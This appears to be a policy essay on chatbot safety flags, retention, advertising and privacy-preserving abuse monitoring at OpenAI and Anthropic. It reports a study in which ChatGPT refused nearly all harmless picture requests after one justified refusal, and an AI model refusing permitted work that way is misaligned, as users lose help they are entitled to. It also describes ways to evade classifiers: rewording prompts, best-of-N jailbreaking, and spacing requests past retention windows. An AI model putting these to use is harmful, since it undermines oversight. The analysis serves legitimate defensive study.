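A serious argument against showing users every safety signal is that some could use the signals to avoid detection. If ChatGPT displayed an account's violence flag in its settings, someone planning an attack could keep rewording their messages until the flag stayed off, and could teach others to do the same. Notifying users about a flag might also alert someone whom the police were about to visit.

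Disclosure could harm a person in crisis in other ways. If a company told them it had marked them as a suicide risk, they might feel accused and stop talking to anyone about their suicidal thoughts. If a violent partner had access to their phone, a visible note could reveal that they had been asking for help. It isn't clear how often either would happen, but the second could be extremely dangerous even if rare.

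Neither concern justifies hiding every signal. OpenAI already shows users their age category, even though teenagers have a motive to get around it. Seeing an old score would also help users evade today's classifier much less than instant feedback would.

Partial disclosure could solve much of the problem. A provider could reveal that a flag exists, what kind it is and what it changes, while keeping the exact trigger and threshold secret. It should probably not explain what wording would have avoided a violence flag, even though the EU Court suggested that kind of explanation for credit checks. It could show the full text of self-harm notes on request after the user re-enters their password. That would offer some protection against a partner who picks up an unlocked phone, though not against one who knows the password.

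If immediate notice would be dangerous, the provider could delay it until an investigation ends or the risk has passed. The harm from waiting depends on how long the signal lasts. A user who learns about a seven-year score after six months still has six and a half years in which a correction could help, but a user who learns about a 30-day self-harm note on the 31st day can no longer prevent any of its effects. Delay should therefore be rare for notes about self-harm.

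An independent reviewer could examine what the user can't see. The EU Court required a similar procedure for trade secrets in the Dun & Bradstreet case. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests. The Court also rejected national rules that automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. Review by a regulator or court would also suit secrets about how a classifier detects threats.

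The main difficulty would be getting a decision in time. OQ complained to her regulator in October 2018, the regulator rejected the complaint in June 2020, and the EU Court ruled in December 2023. A safety summary would have expired long before then, so a review of chatbot signals would have to take days.

### Can outsiders detect a hidden flag?

Without access to a provider's records, researchers can only look for signs of a flag in the chatbot's behaviour. In *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) tried this with ChatGPT on 14 November 2025, when it ran on GPT-5.1. In 30 separate conversations, DeVilling uploaded a watermarked photograph from a property listing and asked ChatGPT to remove the white text. ChatGPT refused, and then refused to draw a clean version of the room.

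In each conversation, DeVilling next asked for four unrelated pictures, such as a kitchen and a coffee cup, and a short piece of code. ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 picture requests but wrote the code every time. In ten comparison conversations without the photograph, it refused none of the 40 picture requests. One justified refusal evidently led ChatGPT to refuse almost all later picture requests in the same conversation.

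The effect disappeared in each new conversation. Across all 30 sessions, DeVilling saw no account-level escalation, meaning no warnings and no extra caution at the start of later sessions. DeVilling first concludes that ChatGPT's safety system works only within a session, but then makes the safer claim that account-level systems might exist and work over longer periods.

OpenAI could have recorded every one of those violations without changing how ChatGPT behaved. OpenAI might also flag an account only after more than 30 violations, a more serious offence than removing a watermark, or a human review that takes several days. Even if each session had an independent 9% chance of causing a visible escalation, there would be about a 6% chance of seeing none in 30 sessions.

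The study was also small, with one researcher and one type of violation. DeVilling sorted all 120 picture requests by the time since the first refusal, but had not systematically recorded timings for the first 20 sessions. The refusals in that breakdown also add up to 117 instead of 116. These record-keeping problems hardly affect the very large difference between the two groups, but they weaken the paper's claim that the effect didn't fade over ten minutes.

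DeVilling ran the test six months before OpenAI announced safety summaries, so it can't show whether they exist for any account or how they work. Repeating it today with the same photograph wouldn't help, because a watermark is outside the summaries' scope. A new test would have to use conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence. More guarded replies in later chats would be good evidence of a lasting signal, but if the replies didn't change, only OpenAI's records could show whether a signal was there.

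## When does a safety record become a hidden profile?

A safety record becomes a hidden profile when the provider can use it for purposes beyond addressing the danger that prompted it, and the person it describes can't find that out. Of the signals covered so far, Anthropic's seven-year classification scores come closest. ChatGPT's age category is a profile, but users can see it. It's unclear whether OpenAI's notes about self-harm qualify, because nobody outside the company can check the limits it has promised.

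### Six tests

A hospital file is sensitive and may last for decades, yet few people would call it a hidden profile, because patients can usually read it and strict rules limit what the hospital does with it. Sensitivity and long retention are therefore not enough on their own. This table applies six tests to three signals, using what OpenAI and Anthropic have published:

| Test | Self-harm note (ChatGPT) | Age category (ChatGPT) | Seven-year score (Claude) |
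|---|---|---|---|
| How sensitive is the inference? | Very | Moderately | It depends: a spam score reveals little, a self-harm score a lot |
| Does the provider reuse it? | OpenAI promises to use it only for serious safety concerns | Yes, to decide who sees adverts | Not stated |
| How long does it last? | A limited but undisclosed time | Until a new prediction or verification changes it | Up to seven years, sometimes longer |
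| Who can see it? | ChatGPT; staff access not stated | The user and OpenAI | Not stated |
| Does it link products or accounts? | Not stated | It belongs to one account | Not stated |
| Can the person learn of it? | Not through settings | The category, but not the score | Not through settings |

The last test should count most, because someone who knows about a record can challenge the rest of it. A reasonable rule would require any record the person can't see to pass all the other tests. The self-harm note might pass if OpenAI keeps its promises. The seven-year score fails on duration alone, unless Anthropic can show that a six-year-old score still helps prevent harm.

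A reader can learn little about a person from one old score, but much more from a dated series. If the family's account in the Raine lawsuit is right, the scores show a boy's decline over several months without including anything he wrote.

### What ChatGPT's visible memory contains

The best evidence of what software can infer from ordinary chats comes from user-controlled memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 65 people. They were among 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had obtained their chat histories under European data-protection law and donated them.

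ChatGPT created 96% of the entries unprompted. The team identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so it would have missed requests phrased another way. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) points out that the figure doesn't show that users lacked control over their memory or that OpenAI broke its own policies.

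Personal data, as European law defines it, appeared in 28% of the entries, and 7% contained an especially protected kind, most often health data. Among participants, 54% had at least one entry with especially protected data in memory, and 35% had health information.

The team also found psychological insights in 52% of the entries. One entry recorded a fear of failure over career decisions. But nearly three-quarters of these entries contained a "desire", a category that includes ordinary preferences, so many may be mundane. GPT-4o labelled the entries and agreed with human annotators 93% of the time on the psychological categories and 74% on the legal ones, so the 28% figure for the legal categories is less reliable.

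A model acting as judge rated 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased from what people had written and another 14% as logical inferences, leaving 9% with weak support or none. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is harmless, but a similar guess based on a question about overdoses would not be.

All of these entries came from memory that users can open and edit. The study therefore shows what a chatbot can infer, but it is not evidence of what OpenAI's safety systems store.

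Writing memory entries from conversations takes few examples and little computing time. Dash and colleagues gave mid-sized open models ten examples and asked them to predict ChatGPT's entries. Human raters judged about 84% of the predictions very similar to the real ones, and the models needed less than half a second per message. When the team ran them on every message, the share of entries with personal data rose to 35%. A provider that keeps flagged conversations for two years could therefore turn them into a profile at any time during that period, even if none exists yet.

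Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied 7,051 entries from an older version of ChatGPT's memory, drawn from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They found that 95% of the entries were created automatically and that 41% disclosed something about health. But most of those disclosures were details such as age or occupation, and they rated 82% of all entries as carrying no privacy risk. Stigmatised conditions, including mental illness and drug use, appeared in about 2%.

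Zaman and Hoque also argue that memory favours the riskiest details. Their numbers don't support this, because high-risk material made up 3.6% of both the conversations and the memories. Their examples are more persuasive in showing that memory can turn a passing symptom into a lasting trait. In one, a question about a cough and a mild fever became a note that the user "experiences" both. A safety summary that dropped the date of a crisis would make the same mistake, with worse consequences.

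### Advertising

OpenAI began testing adverts in February 2026, and adults on its Free and Go plans may now see them. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers never receive a user's chats, memories, name or email address. If personalisation is on, past chats and memory can help select adverts. OpenAI's list of the signals it uses doesn't include safety summaries or classification scores.

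The age category affects advertising because OpenAI shows no adverts to accounts it believes belong to under-18s. Few people would object to that reuse, but it gives the company a financial interest in the system's errors, since adults mistaken for minors stop seeing adverts and minors mistaken for adults may start seeing them.

OpenAI has already loosened its limits on where adverts can appear. At launch, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* ruled out adverts near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April, the company stopped blocking adverts near medical, legal and financial advice by default, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. It still bars adverts from conversations about a user's own physical or mental health. The research company SE Ranking later found adverts on 28.7% of the healthcare prompts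 it tried, but these were commercial queries, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI broke its rule.

With personalisation on, the system that selects adverts also considers "nonsensitive information about the user's past conversations", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*. To respect that limit, software has to classify past conversations as sensitive or not. For example, to keep mental health out of advertising, it has to identify which users have discussed the subject.

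Advertisers can also use their own data to target people by email address, phone number or phone identifier, according to *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts* (Cox, 2026). The Insider's Russian summary of the article adds that a list needs more than 25,000 matches before an advertiser can target it. OpenAI said that it usually deletes the uploaded file within a day and doesn't reveal who matched. This matching is consistent with OpenAI's promise never to hand over email addresses, because the advertiser already has them. But it links ChatGPT accounts to other companies' customer lists, which the fifth test is meant to catch.

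OpenAI could do this matching equally well with a phone number it keeps to recognise a banned user. There is no evidence that it has done so, but Twitter has done something close to it. In 2022, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million after the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused it of targeting adverts with phone numbers and email addresses that users had supplied for account security. Digiday's *OpenAI would like to remind marketers* recalls a similar history at Facebook, which settled with the FTC over its privacy promises in 2011, before a quiz app harvested data on up to 87 million people.

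### Model training and human reviewers

Anthropic trains Claude on the chats of users who have opted in. But under one version of its privacy policy, the company may use flagged chats to train models for its safety team, whatever the user chose. This use is close to the original purpose of flagging, and better classifiers could reduce false flags. However, if a novelist refuses training and is then wrongly flagged, the company's mistake allows it to train on the flagged chats anyway.

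OpenAI's setting is on by default for personal accounts, and it can lead to people reading users' conversations. In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and rate ChatGPT's replies. The contractors don't see usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first but acknowledges that some gets through.

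According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, which retells Cox's findings, each conversation came with a "user memories summary", an overview of the person's past use of ChatGPT that sometimes included their location. Software had compiled the memories to personalise replies, but contractors read the summary for a different purpose. Neither source mentions safety summaries or account flags, so there is no evidence that contractors saw those.

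OpenAI's filter looks for names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. A sentence about someone's fear of failure contains none of these, so the filter could work as designed and still miss much of what Dash and colleagues found. Opting out doesn't cover conversations from before the user changed the setting.

Cox asked OpenAI whether it had ever explicitly told users that contractors might read their prompts, and the company didn't answer directly. It later pointed to a page stating that people may review content to "improve model performance". On its website, OpenAI had mostly discussed human review in connection with rule-breaking and safety, so a careful reader could have concluded that people reviewed only flagged chats.

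### Courts, police and breaches

A court order can override a deletion schedule, and no provider can promise to refuse a valid one. In May 2025, a US judge told OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. The users had nothing to do with the dispute, but the order covered even chats they had deleted themselves, and OpenAI had to keep saving new chats until late September. A similar order could preserve a safety summary long after its expiry date.

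Chatbot providers can send information to police without being asked. OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that human reviewers could refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to others to police, and that it was not referring self-harm cases. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* collected the objections. Some critics feared that armed officers would make a mental health crisis worse, and others expected the monitoring to widen under public and government pressure.

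OpenAI's standard widened within months, when the company dropped its requirement for evidence of imminent planning after the Tumbler Ridge killings. Many people would support that change given what happened, but OpenAI may now apply the new standard to users whose conversations it stored under the old one.

Data can leak whatever a company's policy is. Meta stopped working with Mercor, the company that pays the Project Lily contractors, after a data breach at Mercor, although IBTimes Australia reports no connection between the breach and the project. According to The Insider, Google indexed conversations that ChatGPT users had shared by link, until OpenAI switched the feature off. Neither incident is known to have exposed safety signals.

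The longer a company keeps a safety record, the more likely a breach will expose it. Suppose a company has a 2% chance each year of a breach that reaches its safety records. A score kept for seven years then has about a 13% chance of exposure, compared with less than 0.2% for a note deleted after 30 days. Even without the conversations, a thief could use a list of email addresses of users with high self-harm scores for blackmail.

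### Facebook's suicide-risk scores

Facebook built a comparable system long before chatbots had memory. In March 2017, it began testing software in the United States that looked for signs of suicide risk in posts and live videos. It extended the software to most other countries that November, and users couldn't opt out. The software analyzed the wording of each post and its replies, including comments from friends such as "Are you ok?" Business Insider reported in 2019 that each post received a score from 0 to 1. Staff reviewed the posts that looked most serious, and could show the person a helpline or contact local emergency services.

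Facebook at first didn't use its self-harm detection software in the European Union, where strict rules on health data made it hard to score everyone's posts without explicit consent. In 2020, it introduced a reduced version there that could make a likely self-harm post less visible but didn't send it to the reviewers who could call for help.

The gaps in what Facebook disclosed resemble today's. The company told Business Insider that after 30 days it deleted scores too low for review, but it didn't say how long it kept the high ones. Barnett and Torous (2019) argued in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* that the work was enough like medical research to need similar safeguards. They asked for informed consent, ethical oversight and published evidence that outsiders could assess.

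Little is known about the results. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said in November 2018 that the company had helped emergency services reach about 3,500 people in a year. He didn't say how many of them were in danger. The New York Times obtained four police reports that winter and found mixed outcomes. In South Carolina, Facebook helped police find a man who was livestreaming a suicide attempt. In Ohio, an officer insisted on a hospital evaluation for a woman who told him she wasn't suicidal.

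The known harm in these cases came from false alarms and police visits, and there is no public evidence that Facebook used the suicide scores to sell adverts. But in May 2017, The Australian reported on a leaked document in which Facebook told an advertiser that it could identify when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it didn't offer tools to target people by emotional state. The two systems were separate, but the episode shows why a promise about how data will be used matters so much when a company can both infer distress and sell adverts.

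### Do people hold back when they know about monitoring?

Studies of therapy and medicine suggest that some people withhold information when they fear the consequences of sharing it. Blanchard and Farber (2020) surveyed 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy percent gave fear of practical consequences as a reason, especially involuntary hospitalisation, and nearly half said they would be more honest if the threat of hospitalisation were smaller. The survey covered only people who had concealed something, so it can't show how common concealment is.

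A randomised trial gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Ford and colleagues (1997) played recordings of a doctor's appointment to 562 Californian high-school students and varied what the doctor promised about confidentiality:

| What the doctor promised | Students willing to return |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% |
| Confidentiality, with exceptions | 62% |
| Complete confidentiality | 72% |

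Promising confidentiality with stated exceptions did about ten points worse than an absolute promise, but better than saying nothing. If chatbot users react similarly, a provider that explains its safety notes plainly might lose less trust than one that leaves people to find out from a news report. The students were imagining an appointment, though, and people may trust a doctor's promise more than a technology company's.

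Surveillance can also discourage people from reading. Penney (2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles about terrorism-related topics fell after the June 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Those readers weren't looking for help, though, and they had more reason to fear a government than a helpline.

None of this research involved chatbots. Some users in the Project Lily conversations asked ChatGPT to keep a secret, so many ChatGPT users apparently don't expect anyone to read what they write. Their openness is therefore little evidence of how they would behave if they understood the monitoring.

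Researchers could already test for a chilling effect using the chat histories that Zaman and Hoque collected, which run to February 2026 and cover several months on either side of OpenAI's disclosure about the police. If users mentioned suicide or drug use less often after August 2025, that would suggest such an effect, although changes in ChatGPT itself could also explain the drop.

### What would make the promises checkable

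OpenAI can reasonably answer the charge of hidden profiling by pointing out that its safety summaries are narrow and temporary, while the memories that Dash and colleagues studied cover people's names, work, wishes and plans. A few lines about one danger, deleted after two weeks, would be much less useful to an advertiser or a thief. This answer is convincing if OpenAI's description is accurate, but outsiders cannot currently verify it.

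An independent auditor could test whether the summaries stay within their narrow scope by comparing a random sample with the original conversations and counting the statements in the summaries that have nothing to do with danger.

Expiry is hard to verify. If a new warning restarts the period, a 30-day note about someone who has a bad night every three weeks could last for years. OpenAI would need to publish the length of the period and the share of notes in continuous use for more than, say, three months. The auditor should also check that deleting a note removes the copies in logs and backups, and any score that software derived from it.

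OpenAI could show that it doesn't reuse the notes by logging every time a person or system opens one. The advertising system and the contractors who rate replies should never appear in that log. Legal demands would appear, and OpenAI could publish the number that reached safety records separately from the number that reached ordinary chats. If it later extends the notes to biology or cyber safety, it could announce the date in advance and let existing notes expire under the old rules.

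Anthropic could keep the same kind of log for its classification scores. If the log showed that staff and software almost never consulted scores more than two years old, the company would have little reason to keep scores for seven years.

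## Can providers detect dangerous patterns without reading or keeping conversations?

A provider can look for dangerous patterns without letting its employees read conversations. But its software still has to read the text, and someone has to store enough of it to compare one request with the next. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both designed systems that can leave storage to the customer and give the provider only an alert. They built these systems for businesses and haven't announced either one for consumer chatbots.

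### Why Anthropic began keeping business conversations

Many businesses that use these companies' models have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts or replies after processing them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, prompts and replies are stored for 30 days on every platform that offers these models, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Nothing changed for ordinary Claude users, whose chats Anthropic already stored.

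Anthropic's reason is that some misuse appears only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. If each version had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 would work is about 95%. A system that checks each prompt separately and then discards it would not connect the requests, though anyone who saw the full list would recognise the attack.

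Other attacks consist of questions that are each innocent on their own. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access or which security tools might notice it in another. Security professionals ask all of these questions, but together the questions could mean that someone is planning a break-in.

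By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log that they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* gives a two-year limit for flagged content, the same as for consumers.

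A tamper-proof log should deter a curious reviewer, but it protects customers only if someone outside the review team checks it. Eligible organisations can add audit logs of their own. The 30-day window also has a gap, because if an attacker spaces related requests five weeks apart, no two are in storage at once unless the first triggers a flag.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well AI models reason, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so under Anthropic's rule would have exposed its private questions. In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

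### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In September, Anthropic offered a compromise, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Conversations can stay in the customer's own cloud account, under encryption keys and access rules that the customer controls. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, or the use of stolen login details. Flags go straight to the customer, whose staff investigate them.

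More than 100 businesses helped design this. Many of those in regulated industries told Anthropic that only their own employees can read flagged conversations, because strict rules govern who may see material such as privileged legal documents.

An early version of Anthropic's zero data retention option came out in late November. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers still have to keep prompts and replies for 30 days. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which makes occasional 15-minute scans of the stored text. If the software finds a possible problem, it sends the customer an alert with details of the relevant transcript and alerts Anthropic without giving it access to the text.

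Customers decide separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. A business that chooses only its own storage presumably still has to accept that Anthropic's reviewers may read what the software flags.

Until the new system is widely available, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Real-time classifiers still check their requests, but Anthropic has temporarily given up the stored text it called essential in August. Either the company considers these customers low-risk, or it decided that losing their business would be worse than a few months of weaker detection.

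### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, step by step

OpenAI previewed its own system, Private Safety Processing, in August. Its older safety checks for customers with zero data retention looked at each interaction separately. As OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes it, the new system works like this:

1. A business sends a request to an OpenAI model, and the prompt and reply go into storage. The storage can belong to the customer, or it can be on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.
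2. OpenAI's software reads related interactions together. It looks for patterns such as repeated probing of the safeguards, several accounts working together, or an AI agent that carries on after the user has told it to stop.
3. If the software finds a risk, the customer gets a full alert. OpenAI gets only a category and a severity level.
4. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to act against the customer.
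5. The customer can investigate in its own records. If it wants to appeal, it can choose to show OpenAI the relevant text.

Zero data retention has one exception for images. OpenAI keeps any image that its classifier flags as apparent child sexual abuse material and has a person review it, because US law requires the company to report such material.

OpenAI's software may still be able to read data protected by customer-held keys, even though its staff can't. OpenAI's *EKM Technical FAQ* describes the general process for customer-held keys. OpenAI generates the keys that encrypt the data, then has the customer's key service lock them with a master key that OpenAI never sees. Whenever OpenAI's software needs the data, it sends the customer's service a request to unlock the key. If Private Safety Processing works the same way, OpenAI's software can read the text until the customer cuts off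 access by refusing these requests.

The rollout began in September, according to the Russian news report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* from iXBT. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for that month, and its developer documentation now refers customers to an appendix of that paper.

The documentation also places conditions on the promise. Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing now requires customer-controlled storage. OpenAI can also withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer for particular models, with written notice. It then keeps the content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages and excludes them from human review unless the law requires it. The logs may include a sample of requests as well as flagged ones, and the documentation doesn't specify who holds the encryption keys.

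OpenAI has a stricter option called Safety Retention, which it can apply to customers when it needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Its staff may then read whatever the classifiers flag. Safety Retention is roughly what Anthropic imposed on everyone in June.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Zero data retention with Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
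| Where the text is | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer's cloud account, if chosen | Storage the customer controls |
| How long it stays | 30 days, or longer if flagged | 30 days | No figure in the announcement |
| Who reviews a flag | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| What the provider's staff can see | The flagged text | An alert without the text | Category and severity |

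### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Encryption normally protects data in storage or travelling over a network. But a computer has to decrypt a prompt to reply to it, and an administrator who controls that computer could copy the decrypted text. Confidential computing prevents this with a chip that runs a program in an isolated area and encrypts the area's memory, so that neither the operating system nor the people who manage the computer can read it.

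The user still needs to know which program is running in there. Remote attestation is a way to check from a distance:

1. The chip computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the software in the isolated area.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version the user trusts.
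4. If both are right, the device sends the prompt, encrypted so that only the isolated area can open it.

OpenAI is testing this technology under the name Private Inference, in a trial Sam Altman announced on 25 November 2026. Private Inference is meant to hide prompts and replies from OpenAI even while its models process them, which Private Safety Processing alone doesn't do. Apple takes a similar approach to the Siri requests it handles in the cloud. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese report on the trial, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how its version works, which companies are testing it, when it will launch or what it will cost.

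Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. If the approved version contained an instruction to copy every flagged conversation to OpenAI, its fingerprint would still match. To check for this, an outsider would have to read the source code and confirm that it produces the published fingerprint. Every update changes the fingerprint, so a company that retrains its classifier each month to keep up with new attacks would need a new check each month.

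Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on this infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that the technology can give stronger guarantees than a written policy, but acknowledges challenges including software updates, appeals and incidents. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds that users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, outside network operators and the abuse-monitoring system. The protection is therefore weaker than end-to-end encryption, where only the people at each end can read a message.

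An article on the Cloud Security Alliance website introduces OpenPCC, a stricter privacy standard under which the service stores no prompts and doesn't know who sent them. That would protect users much better against leaks and court orders. But the service couldn't tell whether two requests came from the same person, so it couldn't detect patterns across that person's requests. It would miss Houze's attacker and wouldn't recognise someone who had written about suicide in an earlier conversation.

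### The flag remains after the text has gone

Both companies' designs hide conversations from their staff, but the provider still keeps a record about the customer. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* describes systems that discard the data after analysis and "retain only narrowly defined signals about any abuse detected". A note that an account was involved in a suspected cyberattack is an account flag like those in earlier sections and can have the same consequences.

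OpenAI's "zero data retention" keeps customer content out of the company's abuse-monitoring logs, but the documentation doesn't extend this exclusion to information derived from that content, such as classifier outputs. OpenAI normally keeps these logs for up to 30 days, and longer if reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people.

An alert that contains only a category and a severity level reveals much less than a transcript. With 20 categories and five levels, there would be only 100 possible alerts, so each would carry less than seven bits of information. But an alert marked "self-harm, high" still reveals something very private about a person.

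No system can detect behaviour over time without remembering something, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). In his view, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. He made this comparison before Anthropic announced its new system, which made the two companies' approaches much more similar.

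### Checking an alert without the text

A provider that sees only an alert's category and severity level can't read the flagged conversation to check whether the alert is correct. In the earlier worked example, reading the flagged conversations raised the share of correct flags from 8% to 63%. Anthropic acknowledges that human review helps confirm real misuse and clear false positives, and its new system leaves that review to the customer.

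Sending detailed alerts to the customer works well when the customer is a victim. If a thief uses a bank's stolen login details to plan attacks, the bank has good reason to investigate, and its security team knows what normal use looks like. But if the customer is the attacker, a detailed alert would warn them and reveal what the software noticed. The provider can still close the account based on its own alert, but without having seen the evidence.

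The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details, including on how it would handle false positives. A law firm that the software wrongly flags may have to choose between showing OpenAI a client's confidential documents in an appeal and accepting the penalty. If the firm hands over a transcript, OpenAI needs a way to check that nobody has edited it. It could do this by keeping a hash of each stored conversation, which would reveal any change without revealing the text.

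A provider that never sees the text also learns less about its own mistakes. It could not re-examine old bans under new referral criteria, for example. Customers could partly make up for this by reporting which alerts were right, though they might be slow to admit that their own employees had done something wrong. Providers could then use these reports to publish how often their flags are correct.

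Keeping text on the customer's side may also protect it from lawsuits against the provider. When a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations for the New York Times case, OpenAI said that customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it never had their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had addressed whether a court could reach logs on a customer's servers in a similar case.

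The same article makes the most important criticism of both schemes, that a promise about what employees can see does not cover what the company's software can see. When the article appeared, soon after the two announcements, neither company had published an independent audit or its software's criteria. Gogia, who was discussing only OpenAI's system, called its architecture entirely feasible and said the difficulty was verifying it.

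### What could carry over to consumer chatbots

Private Safety Processing is for eligible businesses and developers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero data retention never applied to ChatGPT's consumer plans. However, OpenAI appears to want to extend some of the technology to consumers. An OpenAI job advert describes a team building confidential computing and end-to-end encryption for ChatGPT, future consumer devices and developers. The head of the Private Inference project called the trial a first step towards private intelligence for everyone.

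Review is the hardest part to transfer to personal accounts. At a bank, one person types the prompt and another investigates the alert. On a personal account they are usually the same person, so an alert about planned violence would go to the person planning it. For self-harm, the alert could go to a contact the user chose in advance. For threats against others, someone at the provider would probably still have to read the conversation before calling the police, because "violence, high" is far too little information to justify sending officers to a house.

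A consumer version could allow for that without opening every chat. The program in the isolated area could be set to release flagged messages only above a certain severity, and only after two reviewers had approved the request and a log like Anthropic's had recorded their names. Attestation would let outsiders confirm that the program contained this rule, but they would still have to trust the classifier that assigns the severity.

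**Safety notes on the user's device.** A provider could also keep a safety summary on the user's device without being able to read it. For example, a program in an isolated area could write a note after Monday's conversation, encrypt it and send it to the user's phone. The provider would keep no copy. On Thursday, the phone would send the note back with the question about painkillers, and the program would open the note, adjust the reply and return an updated version. Someone who broke into the provider's database would find no notes.

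Users could try to withhold the note or restore an older one. To prevent this, the provider could keep a number for each account that goes up with every update, and have the program refuse any note that doesn't match it. Every account would need a number, because if only people with notes had one, the number itself would be a flag. This design wouldn't address a second account, which starts with a clean record, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter's did.

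**Automatic expiry.** Encryption can enforce a time limit better than deleting files one by one. The program could encrypt each note with its own key and destroy the key after, say, 30 days. Every copy would then become unreadable, including copies in backups that the provider had forgotten. The company could not reveal the contents even if a court ordered it to, although a court could order it to stop destroying keys in future. This works only if the keys never leave the isolated area, which attestation could help to establish.

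Coarse categories limit what the provider's staff learn, but they would be a poor substitute for the full note. The label "self-harm, high" could apply to a user who is in danger or to one whose brother is, and the chatbot needs to know which to reply well. A sensible approach would keep the full note inside the isolated area, where only the model uses it, and release only a category. Users could read the note on their own device and perhaps spot mistakes.

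Independent auditors could test such a system with planted conversations. If they planted 3,000 harmless conversations and no text from any of them reached the provider's staff, they could be 95% confident that the leak rate for conversations of that kind was below about 0.1%. They could also plant dangerous conversations to measure how many the system misses. Neither test would catch software that treats a particular person's account differently, so auditors would also need to read the code. They could examine the classifier confidentially, since publishing it would help people evade it.

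All of this would add cost and delay, and confidential computing capacity is already a constraint. OpenAI's project lead said the company was still acquiring enough of it to expand the Private Inference trial beyond a small group of businesses. Serving a billion users this way would require much more capacity.

### What a "Sealed Mode" would cost in detection

Theodore Christakis, a law professor, has proposed a "Sealed Mode" for chatbots. The loss of detection from any such mode depends on how tightly it is sealed:

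| What the mode rules out | What automated systems could still catch | What the provider would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reading the chat | Dangerous messages, and patterns across chats | Human review of flags |
| Also any record after the chat ends | Danger within one chat | Patterns across chats |
| Also any separate safety check during the chat | Only what the chatbot itself responds to | Flags, alerts and referrals |

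At the second level, if a user wrote on Monday that they wanted to die, the message would leave no trace, and their question about painkillers on Thursday would look like a nursing student's. The chatbot could still offer a crisis line on Monday. It could do so at the third level too, because a model has to read a message to answer it, but nobody else would learn that the conversation had happened.

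The provider would probably lose sight of a larger share of dangerous chats than of chats overall, because people with something to hide have more reason to use the sealed mode. For example, if users sealed 5% of harmless chats and 30% of dangerous ones, the provider could still monitor almost 95% of all chats. Attackers would switch to the sealed mode deliberately. A provider could respond by limiting what the chatbot will do in that mode, for example by having it refuse detailed help with hacking or biology, which most people discussing private troubles would not need.

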